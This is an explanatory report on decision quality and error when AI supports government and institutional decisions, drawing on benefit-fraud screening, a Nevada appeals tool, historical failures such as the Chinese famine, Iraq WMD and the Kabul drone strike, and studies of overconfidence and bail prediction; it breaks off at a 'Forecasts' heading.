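# Decision quality and error risk when AI assists institutional and state decisions

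## What does AI do in an institutional decision, and what makes a decision bad?

Governments, armed forces, police forces and companies make very large numbers of decisions that affect people, such as whom to pay, inspect or search, and what to strike. Many of these decisions now involve artificial intelligence (AI). *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Much of what institutions use is decision support, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Some people expect this help to correct old human failings, while others expect it to produce bad decisions faster and in greater numbers.

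The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of the 36 member countries that answered its survey use AI in government. 86 percent use it in internal processes, 75 percent in public services and 36 percent in policymaking. Fifteen of the 36 use generative AI, which produces new text or images, to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. The answers cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out Germany and the United States, so they probably understate current use.

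The April 2026 edition of the US government's own AI inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts fewer agencies (41) and reports slower growth (69 percent), but it examines more closely the 445 "high-impact" uses, where AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies had left out some of the required risk information for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation.

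A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number of users. Neither source's figures measure how many decisions involved the platform.

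### One decision from start to finish

Child Benefit is a weekly payment to people in the United Kingdom who are responsible for a child. In 2026-27 it is £27.05 for the first child. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. In 2025 HMRC suspended payments to more than 23,000 claimants because travel records seemed to show they were abroad. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what happened at each step.

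To gather information, the Home Office used the passenger details that airlines send it before departure. These details record an intention to travel, so a person who cancels a trip still appears in them. For the analysis, the Home Office compared its records with HMRC's list of claimants and returned the names of those who appeared to have been away for a long time (12 weeks or more in the 2024 pilot). In the pilot, experienced HMRC staff then checked the payroll system for signs that each person still had a job in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches. Those staff were not available for the 2025 rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process.

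A match that passed the remaining checks was in effect a recommendation to open an enquiry. HMRC then approved and executed the decision at the same time, opening the enquiry, suspending the payments immediately, and writing to ask for proof of residence. Claimants who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Those who disagreed with the final decision could ask HMRC to reconsider it, or appeal.

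By 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of these cases. It had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300, or 39 percent, ineligible, according to a letter to Parliament from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). HMRC estimates that it protected about £60 million of public money. In Northern Ireland 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible. The match had flagged people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border from the Republic. The true number of eligible families may be somewhat higher than 14,400, because HMRC's process took the benefit away from people who did not reply. Reconsiderations have already helped bring the ineligible total down from 9,600.

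None of this needed AI. It was a comparison of two databases. But institutions now have AI tools for every one of these steps:

- **Sifting.** Brazil's Alice system went through nearly 191,000 public purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits, by the OECD's account.
- **Summarising.** British officials use a tool called Parlex to find and analyse what members of parliament have said on a subject.
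- **Scoring and recommending.** A model estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent, and the office sends the riskiest claims to a caseworker.
- **Simulating.** Margetts (2022), in *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, describes models in which thousands or millions of software "agents" stand in for workers, firms or police officers, so that managers can try out a staffing level before imposing it on anyone.
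- **Drafting.** A language model writes the ruling and an official signs it.
- **Acting.** Software carries out the step itself. Pentagon staff have built about 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to help with their work, as Harper reported.

### Rules, scores and language models

"AI" covers tools that go wrong in quite different ways, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

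A fixed rule is an if-then instruction written by a person, such as "if a claimant has been away for 12 weeks, return the name." The OECD notes that some specialists would not call this AI. Anyone can read the rule and challenge it, and the same facts always give the same answer. When it fails, the rule is badly written or the data are wrong, and it fails for everyone in the same position.

A statistical score comes from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate a probability for a new one. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has scored requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, since May 2022. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the procedure. If a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses payment and refers it to a caseworker.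 The department also mixes in a control group of other requests. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the model produced the referral. The caseworker decides, and the result goes back into the model's training data.

The department found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. That is a real gain, but random selection is a weak comparison, and the result doesn't show how well experienced staff would have chosen. The department also found that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals more often than the fraud among them warranted. Legitimate claimants still got their money, typically a day late, but they had to find extra evidence first. In November 2026 the department was testing another model to pick existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To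 Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

Margetts explains why scores for individuals are more contentious than forecasts for whole populations. An estimate of how many children in a city will need protection helps a council plan. A 65 percent risk score for one child is much harder to interpret, because it describes what happens across many similar cases and the social worker is dealing with only one.

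A large language model is software trained on a great deal of text that generates new text in response to a request. Nevada's employment agency bought one from Google to handle appeals over unemployment benefits. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool would review the hearing and the documents, check state law and produce a ruling, which a human referee would have to sign. Officials expected the tool to draft a ruling in five minutes and a person to review it in another 10 to 30 minutes. The old method took from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool might save no time on simple cases.

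The tool also failed in new ways. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency has fixed these faults, according to its director. Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can misquote a statute. It can also produce hallucinations, which are false events or citations that it presents as fact. Under the contract, staff should judge nine in ten rulings correct. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. The number that reached claimants would depend on the referee's catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that review stops before anyone acts on them.

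Nevada and the British benefits department both rely on a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each decision before it takes effect.

### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Decision quality means how well someone decided given what they could have known at the time, regardless of how things turned out. Suppose a caseworker checks on a family that travel data have flagged as possibly having left Britain. She finds recent payslips from a British employer, a tenancy agreement and a letter from the children's school, so she keeps the payments going. The papers turn out to be expert forgeries, and the family has lived in Spain for a year. The public has lost money, but the caseworker decided well, because evidence of that kind is nearly always sound and no reasonable check would have exposed the forgeries. A colleague who cuts off a family because of one plane ticket has decided badly,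 even if the family really has left.

One result is therefore weak evidence about the person or system behind it. Over thousands of cases, luck mostly evens out, and a poor record begins to count against the method. Sometimes we can judge a decision before we know its results. HMRC's decision to drop its early payroll check in May 2025 was poor even before any family had lost a payment. Its own pilot had already shown that the check cleared 12 percent of matches, and the National Audit Office found no formal assessment of the risk.

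So far this concerns mistakes, where someone has the facts wrong or draws the wrong inference from them. A decision can also be bad because its aim or means are unethical or unlawful. For example, a ministry might want to take benefits away from the families of journalists who criticise it, and use a model to identify those families. If the model identified them all correctly, its error rate would be zero, but the decision would still be unjust. Making the model more accurate would worsen the injustice, because the ministry would miss fewer of the families it was targeting.

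The Child Benefit case raises the milder question of whether HMRC should stop payments before hearing from claimants. HMRC wrongly suspected 14,400 eligible claimants. It says its suspicion of the other 9,300 was correct, but it also stopped their payments without hearing from them first. HMRC maintains that benefit law gives it the discretion to do this, but since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stops payments. Better travel data would have reduced the number of mistakes, but it would not have answered the objection to suspending payments first.

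### Some terms for error

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong, and it can move quite differently from the number of wrong decisions. In HMRC's pilot about 39 percent of 3,656 enquiries fell on eligible claimants, which is roughly 1,400 people. In the rollout the share was about 61 percent, and the number was 14,400. The rate rose by about half and the count rose tenfold, mostly because HMRC opened six times as many enquiries. (HMRC also made it easier to prove eligibility during the rollout, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.)

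Each of those eligible claimants was a false positive, a case wrongly flagged. A false negative is a case that should have been flagged but wasn't, such as a family that has moved abroad and still collects the benefit. If an office lowers the threshold for suspicion, it will usually get fewer false negatives and more false positives. How many more false positives it gets depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the whole population searched. HMRC's pilot began with 200,000 claimants chosen at random, and HMRC judged about 2,200 of them ineligible, or roughly one in ninety.

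Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 claims a 70 percent chance of fraud, about 700 will be fraudulent. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, as when two caseworkers read one file and reach opposite answers. Software that applies one rule to everyone removes that variation but risks correlated error, in which one cause makes many decisions wrong, as with the Northern Ireland families.

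A person who receives a machine's advice can make two kinds of error, and experimenters have looked for both. Automation bias is following the machine's output too readily, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

### Two claims about speed and breadth

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the hopeful case that AI will correct human failings. It cites institutions that ignored climate scientists for decades, reacted poorly to early warnings of COVID-19 and rushed into wars that every side came to regret. AI systems can absorb far more information than people, process it far faster and practise a task millions of times. Tools for checking facts, forecasting and negotiating could therefore address the usual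 causes of bad decisions. The argument assumes that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation and few from malice, which 80,000 Hours acknowledges is a guess. If that is right, better information should prevent much of the harm. But when decision-makers have a bad aim, the same tools help them achieve it.

The opposing claim is that AI will multiply errors. New Zealand's Public Service Association, a trade union, made this claim in August 2026, after a hurried law change had left people with wrongly suspended benefits. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the union warned that relying more on automated decisions, with less human oversight, "risks getting it wrong on an even bigger scale". The union represents the workers whose jobs are at stake, and by its own account people had processed the change that went wrong.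 Its example is therefore evidence of human failure, and its claim about larger failures under automation is a prediction.

A model might halve the error rate and still produce more wrong decisions if the office using it makes five times as many decisions. Governments have so far gathered little evidence on whether AI reduces or increases wrong decisions. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey measure any impact of their AI projects, financial or otherwise. Even when a system's error rate is known, it is hard to interpret without the error rate of the people who did the work before.

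## How have governments and institutions gone badly wrong without AI?

Institutions made disastrous decisions long before they had AI, and investigators have worked out how some of them happened. Four prominent cases are the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, the 2008 financial crisis, the American judgement in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In each case somebody had the right information or could have got it. Whether more information or faster analysis would have prevented the harm depends on where that information stopped and why.

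### China's grain reports

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of China's Communist Party, began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years and merge its farms into huge communes. Officials who reported record harvests won favour, while some who urged caution lost their posts. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents the exaggeration that followed. On 12 July 1958 Fujian province announced a rice yield of about 25 tonnes a hectare, and by 5 September Guangdong had claimed about 450 tonnes. Chinese rice farmers today harvest about seven. All 22 provinces in the paper's data overstated their grain output that year. Jilin overstated it by 13 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

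China's leaders knew that officials exaggerated harvests. In November 1958 the vice premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, allowed for this when he estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. Tan had no independent way to tell how much officials had exaggerated. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage, and the newspapers printed only good news. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case the central government asked for them.

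The Chinese government believed it had too much grain, so in 1959 it cut the area sown by about 10 percent and exported a record 4.16 million tons. Output fell by 15 percent that year, yet the state took more grain from the countryside than in 1958. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) gives a range of estimates for the whole famine, from 16.5 to 45 million deaths. In *Great Leap into Famine* (2011), the economic historian Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million and argues that the 45 million figure assumes an implausibly low death rate in normal years.

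Fan and colleagues studied grain movements for evidence of who knew about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere, while provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to hungry peasants. By 1959, officials in the provinces with the worst famine were already selling more grain back, which suggests that they knew about it. But Beijing did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

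Local officials worked hard to suppress news of the famine. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan province where at least a million people died in about six months, the post office confiscated 1,200 letters begging for help, Michigan Public (2012) reports. According to Ian Johnson's ChinaFile review of Yang Jisheng's book *Tombstone*, a journalist for the state news agency saw corpse after corpse along the road there. Years later he told Yang that he had not dared to write even an internal report, because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth. In the summer of 1959 Mao had purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward and its false reports.

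Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues think the central leadership was largely unaware of the famine until late 1960. Yang believes that the party knew at every level, and Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, writes that Mao received many reports of the famine and still demanded more grain. Bernstein, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), points out that in late 1958 Mao condemned practices that were starving peasants, then revived the same policies after purging Peng. Ó Gráda's verdict is "culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from deliberately starving people.

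The grain data are better evidence of what the provinces knew than of what Beijing didn't know. They show that Beijing failed to act, but Fan and colleagues must argue separately that it would have acted if it had known, because letting peasants die would have been political suicide for Mao. This is a reasonable argument about motive, but Bernstein's evidence shows that Mao had received a serious warning.

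An honest count of the harvest would probably have saved a great many people. China's state granaries held 16.5 million tons of grain in 1960, and deaths fell to about 2 million in 1961 once relief began. Analyzing the reported figures faster would not have helped, because they were already false when they left the provinces. Beijing lacked reports from people who could give accurate figures without fear.

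### Banks and regulators before 2008

In the years before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them. Banks bundled these loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, the securities lost much of their value, and firms that had bought them with borrowed money collapsed or needed rescue. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up to find the causes, concluded that the crisis was avoidable.

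Much of the relevant information was public. HousingWire lists the warning signs the commission identified, including a sharp rise in household mortgage debt, widespread reports of predatory lending and rapid growth in unregulated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had the power to set prudent mortgage standards and didn't use it. The commission called this a "pivotal failure".

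Some risk managers inside the banks raised concerns and were overruled. Fan and colleagues recount that Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, fired two dissenting chief risk managers shortly before the firm went bankrupt. They suggest that this discouraged other employees from speaking up. At Citigroup, the risk could go unnoticed without anyone suppressing information. Its former chief executive told the commission that a $40 billion holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention, since the ratings indicated that they were safe.

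At the height of the housing boom, most Wall Street employees who worked on mortgage securities were buying homes with their own money, according to a 2014 study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong that Fan and colleagues cite. People who privately expected a crash would have been selling. Some bankers may have known the truth and hidden it, but the study is evidence against this as a general explanation.

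By early 2011, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed "human action and inaction" rather than "computer models gone haywire", although it also criticised banks and rating agencies for letting mathematical models replace judgement. The commission's four Republicans rejected the six Democrats' conclusions and issued two dissents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*. One dissent blamed government housing policy, and the other stressed that countries with quite different rules had suffered similar bubbles.

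In September 2008, regulators had to decide within days which firms to rescue, even though they had a poor picture of which firms owed what to whom. Fast, complete data on those debts would have helped them greatly. But they already had enough information years earlier to act on the lending itself.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of joint judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Investigators then searched the country, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that the agencies had been wrong in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraqi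 weapons.

Much of the nuclear case concerned some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to import. Most of the agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The political scientist Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, calls this plausible but also notes evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for conventional rockets, which turned out to be correct. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, doubted that the tubes were meant for them, and so did the State Department's intelligence bureau. The final estimate included their dissent as a minority view.

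The correct doubts about biological weapons did not get that far. The agencies relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him directly. Some CIA officers suspected he was a fabricator, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his story at the United Nations in February 2003.

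The evidence was also old. After UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, the analysts relied on what they knew of Saddam Hussein's earlier behaviour. He had once hidden such weapons, so they tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them successfully.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. The invasion began within two weeks. The government had other reasons for wanting a war, so the estimate was not the sole cause. Friedman notes that senior officials also made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could stabilise Iraq. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi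 civilians.

Better information in 2002, especially a chance to question Curveball, might well have produced a more cautious estimate. By March 2003 better information was available, but leaders who had already made up their minds set it aside. Faster analysis would have made little difference at either point.

### The strike in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what followed at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In 36 hours his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks. Some of it conflicted, but several reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla arrived at a compound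 that the military associated with ISIS-K. As many as six drones watched the compound that morning, and the military followed the car for about eight hours. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a missile at the car, which had just parked in a courtyard.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid group called Nutrition and Education International. Analysts had watched men load the car at a compound that contained the group's office, and thought the cargo was explosives. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest, Hayat, was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

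The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) found no violation of law. It attributed the deaths to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, gave reporters an example, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. The airport bomber had used a computer bag, so when the men in the Corolla took a computer bag from someone, the people watching thought it significant. The inspector general thought the intelligence itself had probably been sound and the mistake was connecting it to this house and this car.

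Longer observation can make such a mistake worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analysts began with a 5 percent suspicion that the car carried a bomb, and then saw five ambiguous things, such as a bag changing hands or jugs going into the boot. If an aid worker does these things as often as a bomber, the suspicion should stay at 5 percent. But if the analysts treat each one as twice as likely to come from a bomber, the odds double five times and the suspicion reaches 63 percent, and the analysts would feel that they had been patient and careful.

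Information also failed to reach the people making the decision. The support teams operating the drones could give the strike team extra context only through a secure chat. Said found that the video, when studied closely, showed a child at the compound two minutes before the strike. The military was then slow to tell the public what it knew. Within three hours of the strike, analysts believed the missile had killed three children, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Central Command acknowledged that day that there might be civilian casualties, but three days later the country's top military officer, General Mark Milley, still called the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the *New York Times* had identified Ahmadi.

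McKenzie insisted that nobody had rushed the strike, but Said thought the team had too little time for careful analysis, as Just Security points out. They may both be right, since the team had eight hours to watch the car, but that is little time to find out who owned it. One fact about the driver's employer would have helped more than extra drones, which would just have added more ambiguous pictures. Faster analysis might also have helped, more than in any of the other cases, because software or another analyst might have spotted the child in time to stop the launch.

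### Why the mistakes survived

Reports can become badly distorted even when nobody tells an enormous lie. If a village, a commune, a county and a province each add 20 percent to the harvest figure before passing it up, the final number is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times the truth. Sichuan's reported harvest total for 1958 was twice the true figure. A sensible superior would discount such reports, as superiors do in an economic model by Canice Prendergast that Fan and colleagues discuss. In that model, flattery still destroys information but does not push decisions in one direction. Mao's government was misled in one direction, probably because it wanted the good news to be true.

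Conformity is harder to detect than flattery because the people involved are sincere. The Silberman–Robb commission found no case in which political pressure had made an analyst change a judgement about Iraq, but it described a climate that discouraged doubts about the accepted view. Agreement in that climate is weaker evidence than it seems. If ten analysts believe in mobile laboratories because they have all read Curveball's story, they are all relying on one source. Friedman's review of research finds that groups with varied views often correct their members' errors, while people who already agree can push each other towards more extreme positions.

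Penalties for mistakes also affect decisions. Suppose an officer considers it ten times as bad to miss a real car bomb as to strike an innocent car. A strike then seems right whenever the chance of a bomb is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. At that threshold, ten of every eleven strikes would hit innocent cars. If the officer loses nothing by a mistaken strike, any chance above zero is enough. Some of this imbalance is reasonable, because bombs kill people. It becomes dangerous when the harm from a false alarm falls entirely on outsiders, such as a family in Kabul. In December 2021 the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for the Kabul strike. The agencies that judged Iraq had a similar incentive, because Americans had recently blamed them for failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001.

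This explanation does not fit China or the banks, where the people who raised true alarms were the ones at risk, so danger was missed for years. An institution can therefore heed too many warnings or too few, depending on whom it punishes. Advice to "take warnings more seriously" would have helped in China in 1959 and at the banks in 2006, but it would have done harm in Kabul.

Outdated information mattered less than one might expect, though it clearly mattered in Iraq. Meng and colleagues also blame it for the Chinese famine, arguing that the state could not adjust its grain quotas to the current harvest. But Fan and colleagues show that the government had cut quotas in flooded provinces in 1954, which suggests it could adjust when it knew about a bad harvest.

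### Measuring overconfidence

All of these cases involve overconfidence, which Friedman has measured among national security officials. He surveyed 1,894 of them at four institutions: the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty countries, and most were military officers or civilian officials in mid-career or above. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned the present, and some were forecasts. Over 90 percent of the people in most of the classes took part, so the results do not come only from people who were eager to volunteer.

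When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 58 percent of the time. When they expressed complete certainty by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Using words instead of numbers did not help much, as 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The pattern appeared in all 19 classes, among both soldiers and civilians, and for both facts and forecasts.

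Friedman compared individuals using the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If such statements are true only 58 percent of the time, the average score is about 0.35. A person who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25.

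These people were good at judging which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer.

The officials also leaned towards false positives. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, a smaller error than the one at 90 percent. Friedman's wording of the questions might have caused this, so he ran an experiment. Half of a group estimated the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010. The other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of estimates, they added up to 110 percent on average, and they exceeded 100 percent in 244 cases. People seem to find it easier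 to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. An analyst asked how likely it is that some tubes are for centrifuges will therefore tend to give too high a number. Friedman recommends asking how likely each possible use is, so that the analyst has to weigh the uses against each other.

He also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading a short explanation of how overconfident earlier classes had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better), and nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution. That is impressive for such brief training, but these officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50 percent to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

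These figures may not apply directly to government decisions, because the officials were answering quickly, without colleagues or files, and had little at stake. Quiz questions can also make people look overconfident if the answers are surprising. Results from everyday intelligence work are more mixed. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. He replies that first impressions shape later analysis, and that officials often have to decide before any careful analysis exists. The Iraq estimate shows that an elaborate process can also end in overconfidence, though it is only one estimate.

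This overconfidence also occurs outside national security. When 775 members of the public took one of the same surveys, they were about as overconfident as the officials. Friedman has found similar results among students and financial professionals, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*.

### What a list of failures leaves out

We can't estimate how often human decisions go wrong from the four historical cases, because they are famous for having gone wrong. Ten disasters could come from twenty decisions or from twenty thousand, and we couldn't tell which from a list of the disasters alone.

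Statistics about failures, like stories about them, can leave out the cases that went well. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), written by a law professor after the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents. The review found that misidentification caused half of the incidents in which US forces harmed civilians in Afghanistan. This finding is useful for preventing such incidents, but it does not show what share of all strikes hit the wrong people, because the review did not count strikes that harmed no civilians.

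McKenzie made a version of this point in defence of his forces, saying they had stopped other attacks in Kabul that nobody heard about because they never happened. That may be true, but it is almost impossible to check, and every institution that has made a serious mistake can say something similar.

Some failures are also missing from the list. If reporters had not traced Ahmadi, the military's records might still describe the Kabul strike as a success. Institutions investigate disasters that somebody has noticed, and they are less likely to notice when the victims are poor, foreign or dead. The known cases may therefore make human decisions in general look worse than they are, while still undercounting the bad ones.

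The same gap weakens conclusions about causes. To show that conformity leads to disaster, a researcher would have to check that it was less common in decisions that went well. Leaders in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were also under pressure and short of information, and they avoided a war. In 1983 a Soviet officer correctly dismissed a computer's warning of an American missile attack. Histories of failure rarely include such successes for comparison, so they are more useful for suggesting possible causes than for proving how much each one matters.

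Friedman's 58 percent is a real rate, because he counted right answers as well as wrong ones, but it applies to quick judgements about world affairs. Most government decisions are more like checking a claimant's payslips. Officials may be much better at those, or worse in ways that a survey about NATO would not reveal.

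## On the same cases, does AI judge better than people?

A fair test gives people and software the same cases. Offices rarely do this because they tend to give software the routine work and keep the difficult files for staff. Suppose the software gets 3 percent of its easy claims wrong and the staff get 10 percent of their hard ones wrong. The software looks better, but the staff might have got only 2 percent of the easy claims wrong. People and software also need the same information about each case, because otherwise a difference in their error rates may only reflect who had the better file.

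The testers must also agree on a measure of harm. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 benefit claims, 50 are fraudulent. Staff miss 20 of the frauds and wrongly accuse 30 honest people, while a model misses 10 frauds and wrongly accuses 60 people. The staff made 50 mistakes and the model made 70, so the staff did better if every mistake counts equally. If missing a fraud is more than three times as bad as accusing an honest person, the model did better. Someone has to choose that ratio, because statistics can't determine it.

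Finally, the testers need to know how each case turned out. Psychologists have long compared experts with simple formulas, rather than AI, on cases where they could find this out. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies of questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) examined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer when given the same information.

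### Bail and the missing outcomes

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The court later finds out whether a released defendant came back and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

This makes it hard to test a model against a judge. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and the judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom and jails the 40 who came alone. If 12 of the 60 miss their trial, a model trained on these records gives everyone with this file a 20 percent risk, and researchers who simulate releasing the other 40 will expect eight of them to miss trial. The real number might be 20, but the records can't show that because those 40 were jailed. Judges have the same trouble learning from experience, since they may hear about a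 released defendant who commits a crime but can't tell which of the people they jailed were harmless.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants the model ranked riskiest, and 56 percent of those released missed a court date. In a simulation, using the model's ranking to decide whom to release cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing missed dates.

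Those two figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files, so the researchers ran another test that largely avoids this assumption. Some judges are more lenient than others, and New York assigned cases to them more or less by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The outcomes for all 90 are on record. The model picks ten of them to jail, and the researchers compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. In tests of this kind, the model matched the strict judges' results while jailing about half as many extra people. This is good evidence that the judges were misjudging risk, although a judge may also care about things the model ignored, such as whether a defendant will lose his job.

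Courts that adopted risk scores have seen much smaller benefits. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges released slightly more people at first, then drifted back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests did not fall. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score did not make judges' cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judges made.

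These results don't contradict the New York study. Kentucky and Dane County used simple points systems, which draw on much less information than the New York model, and judges still made the final decisions. The New York study simulated what a model could achieve if courts followed it, which no court has agreed to do.

### Forecasts

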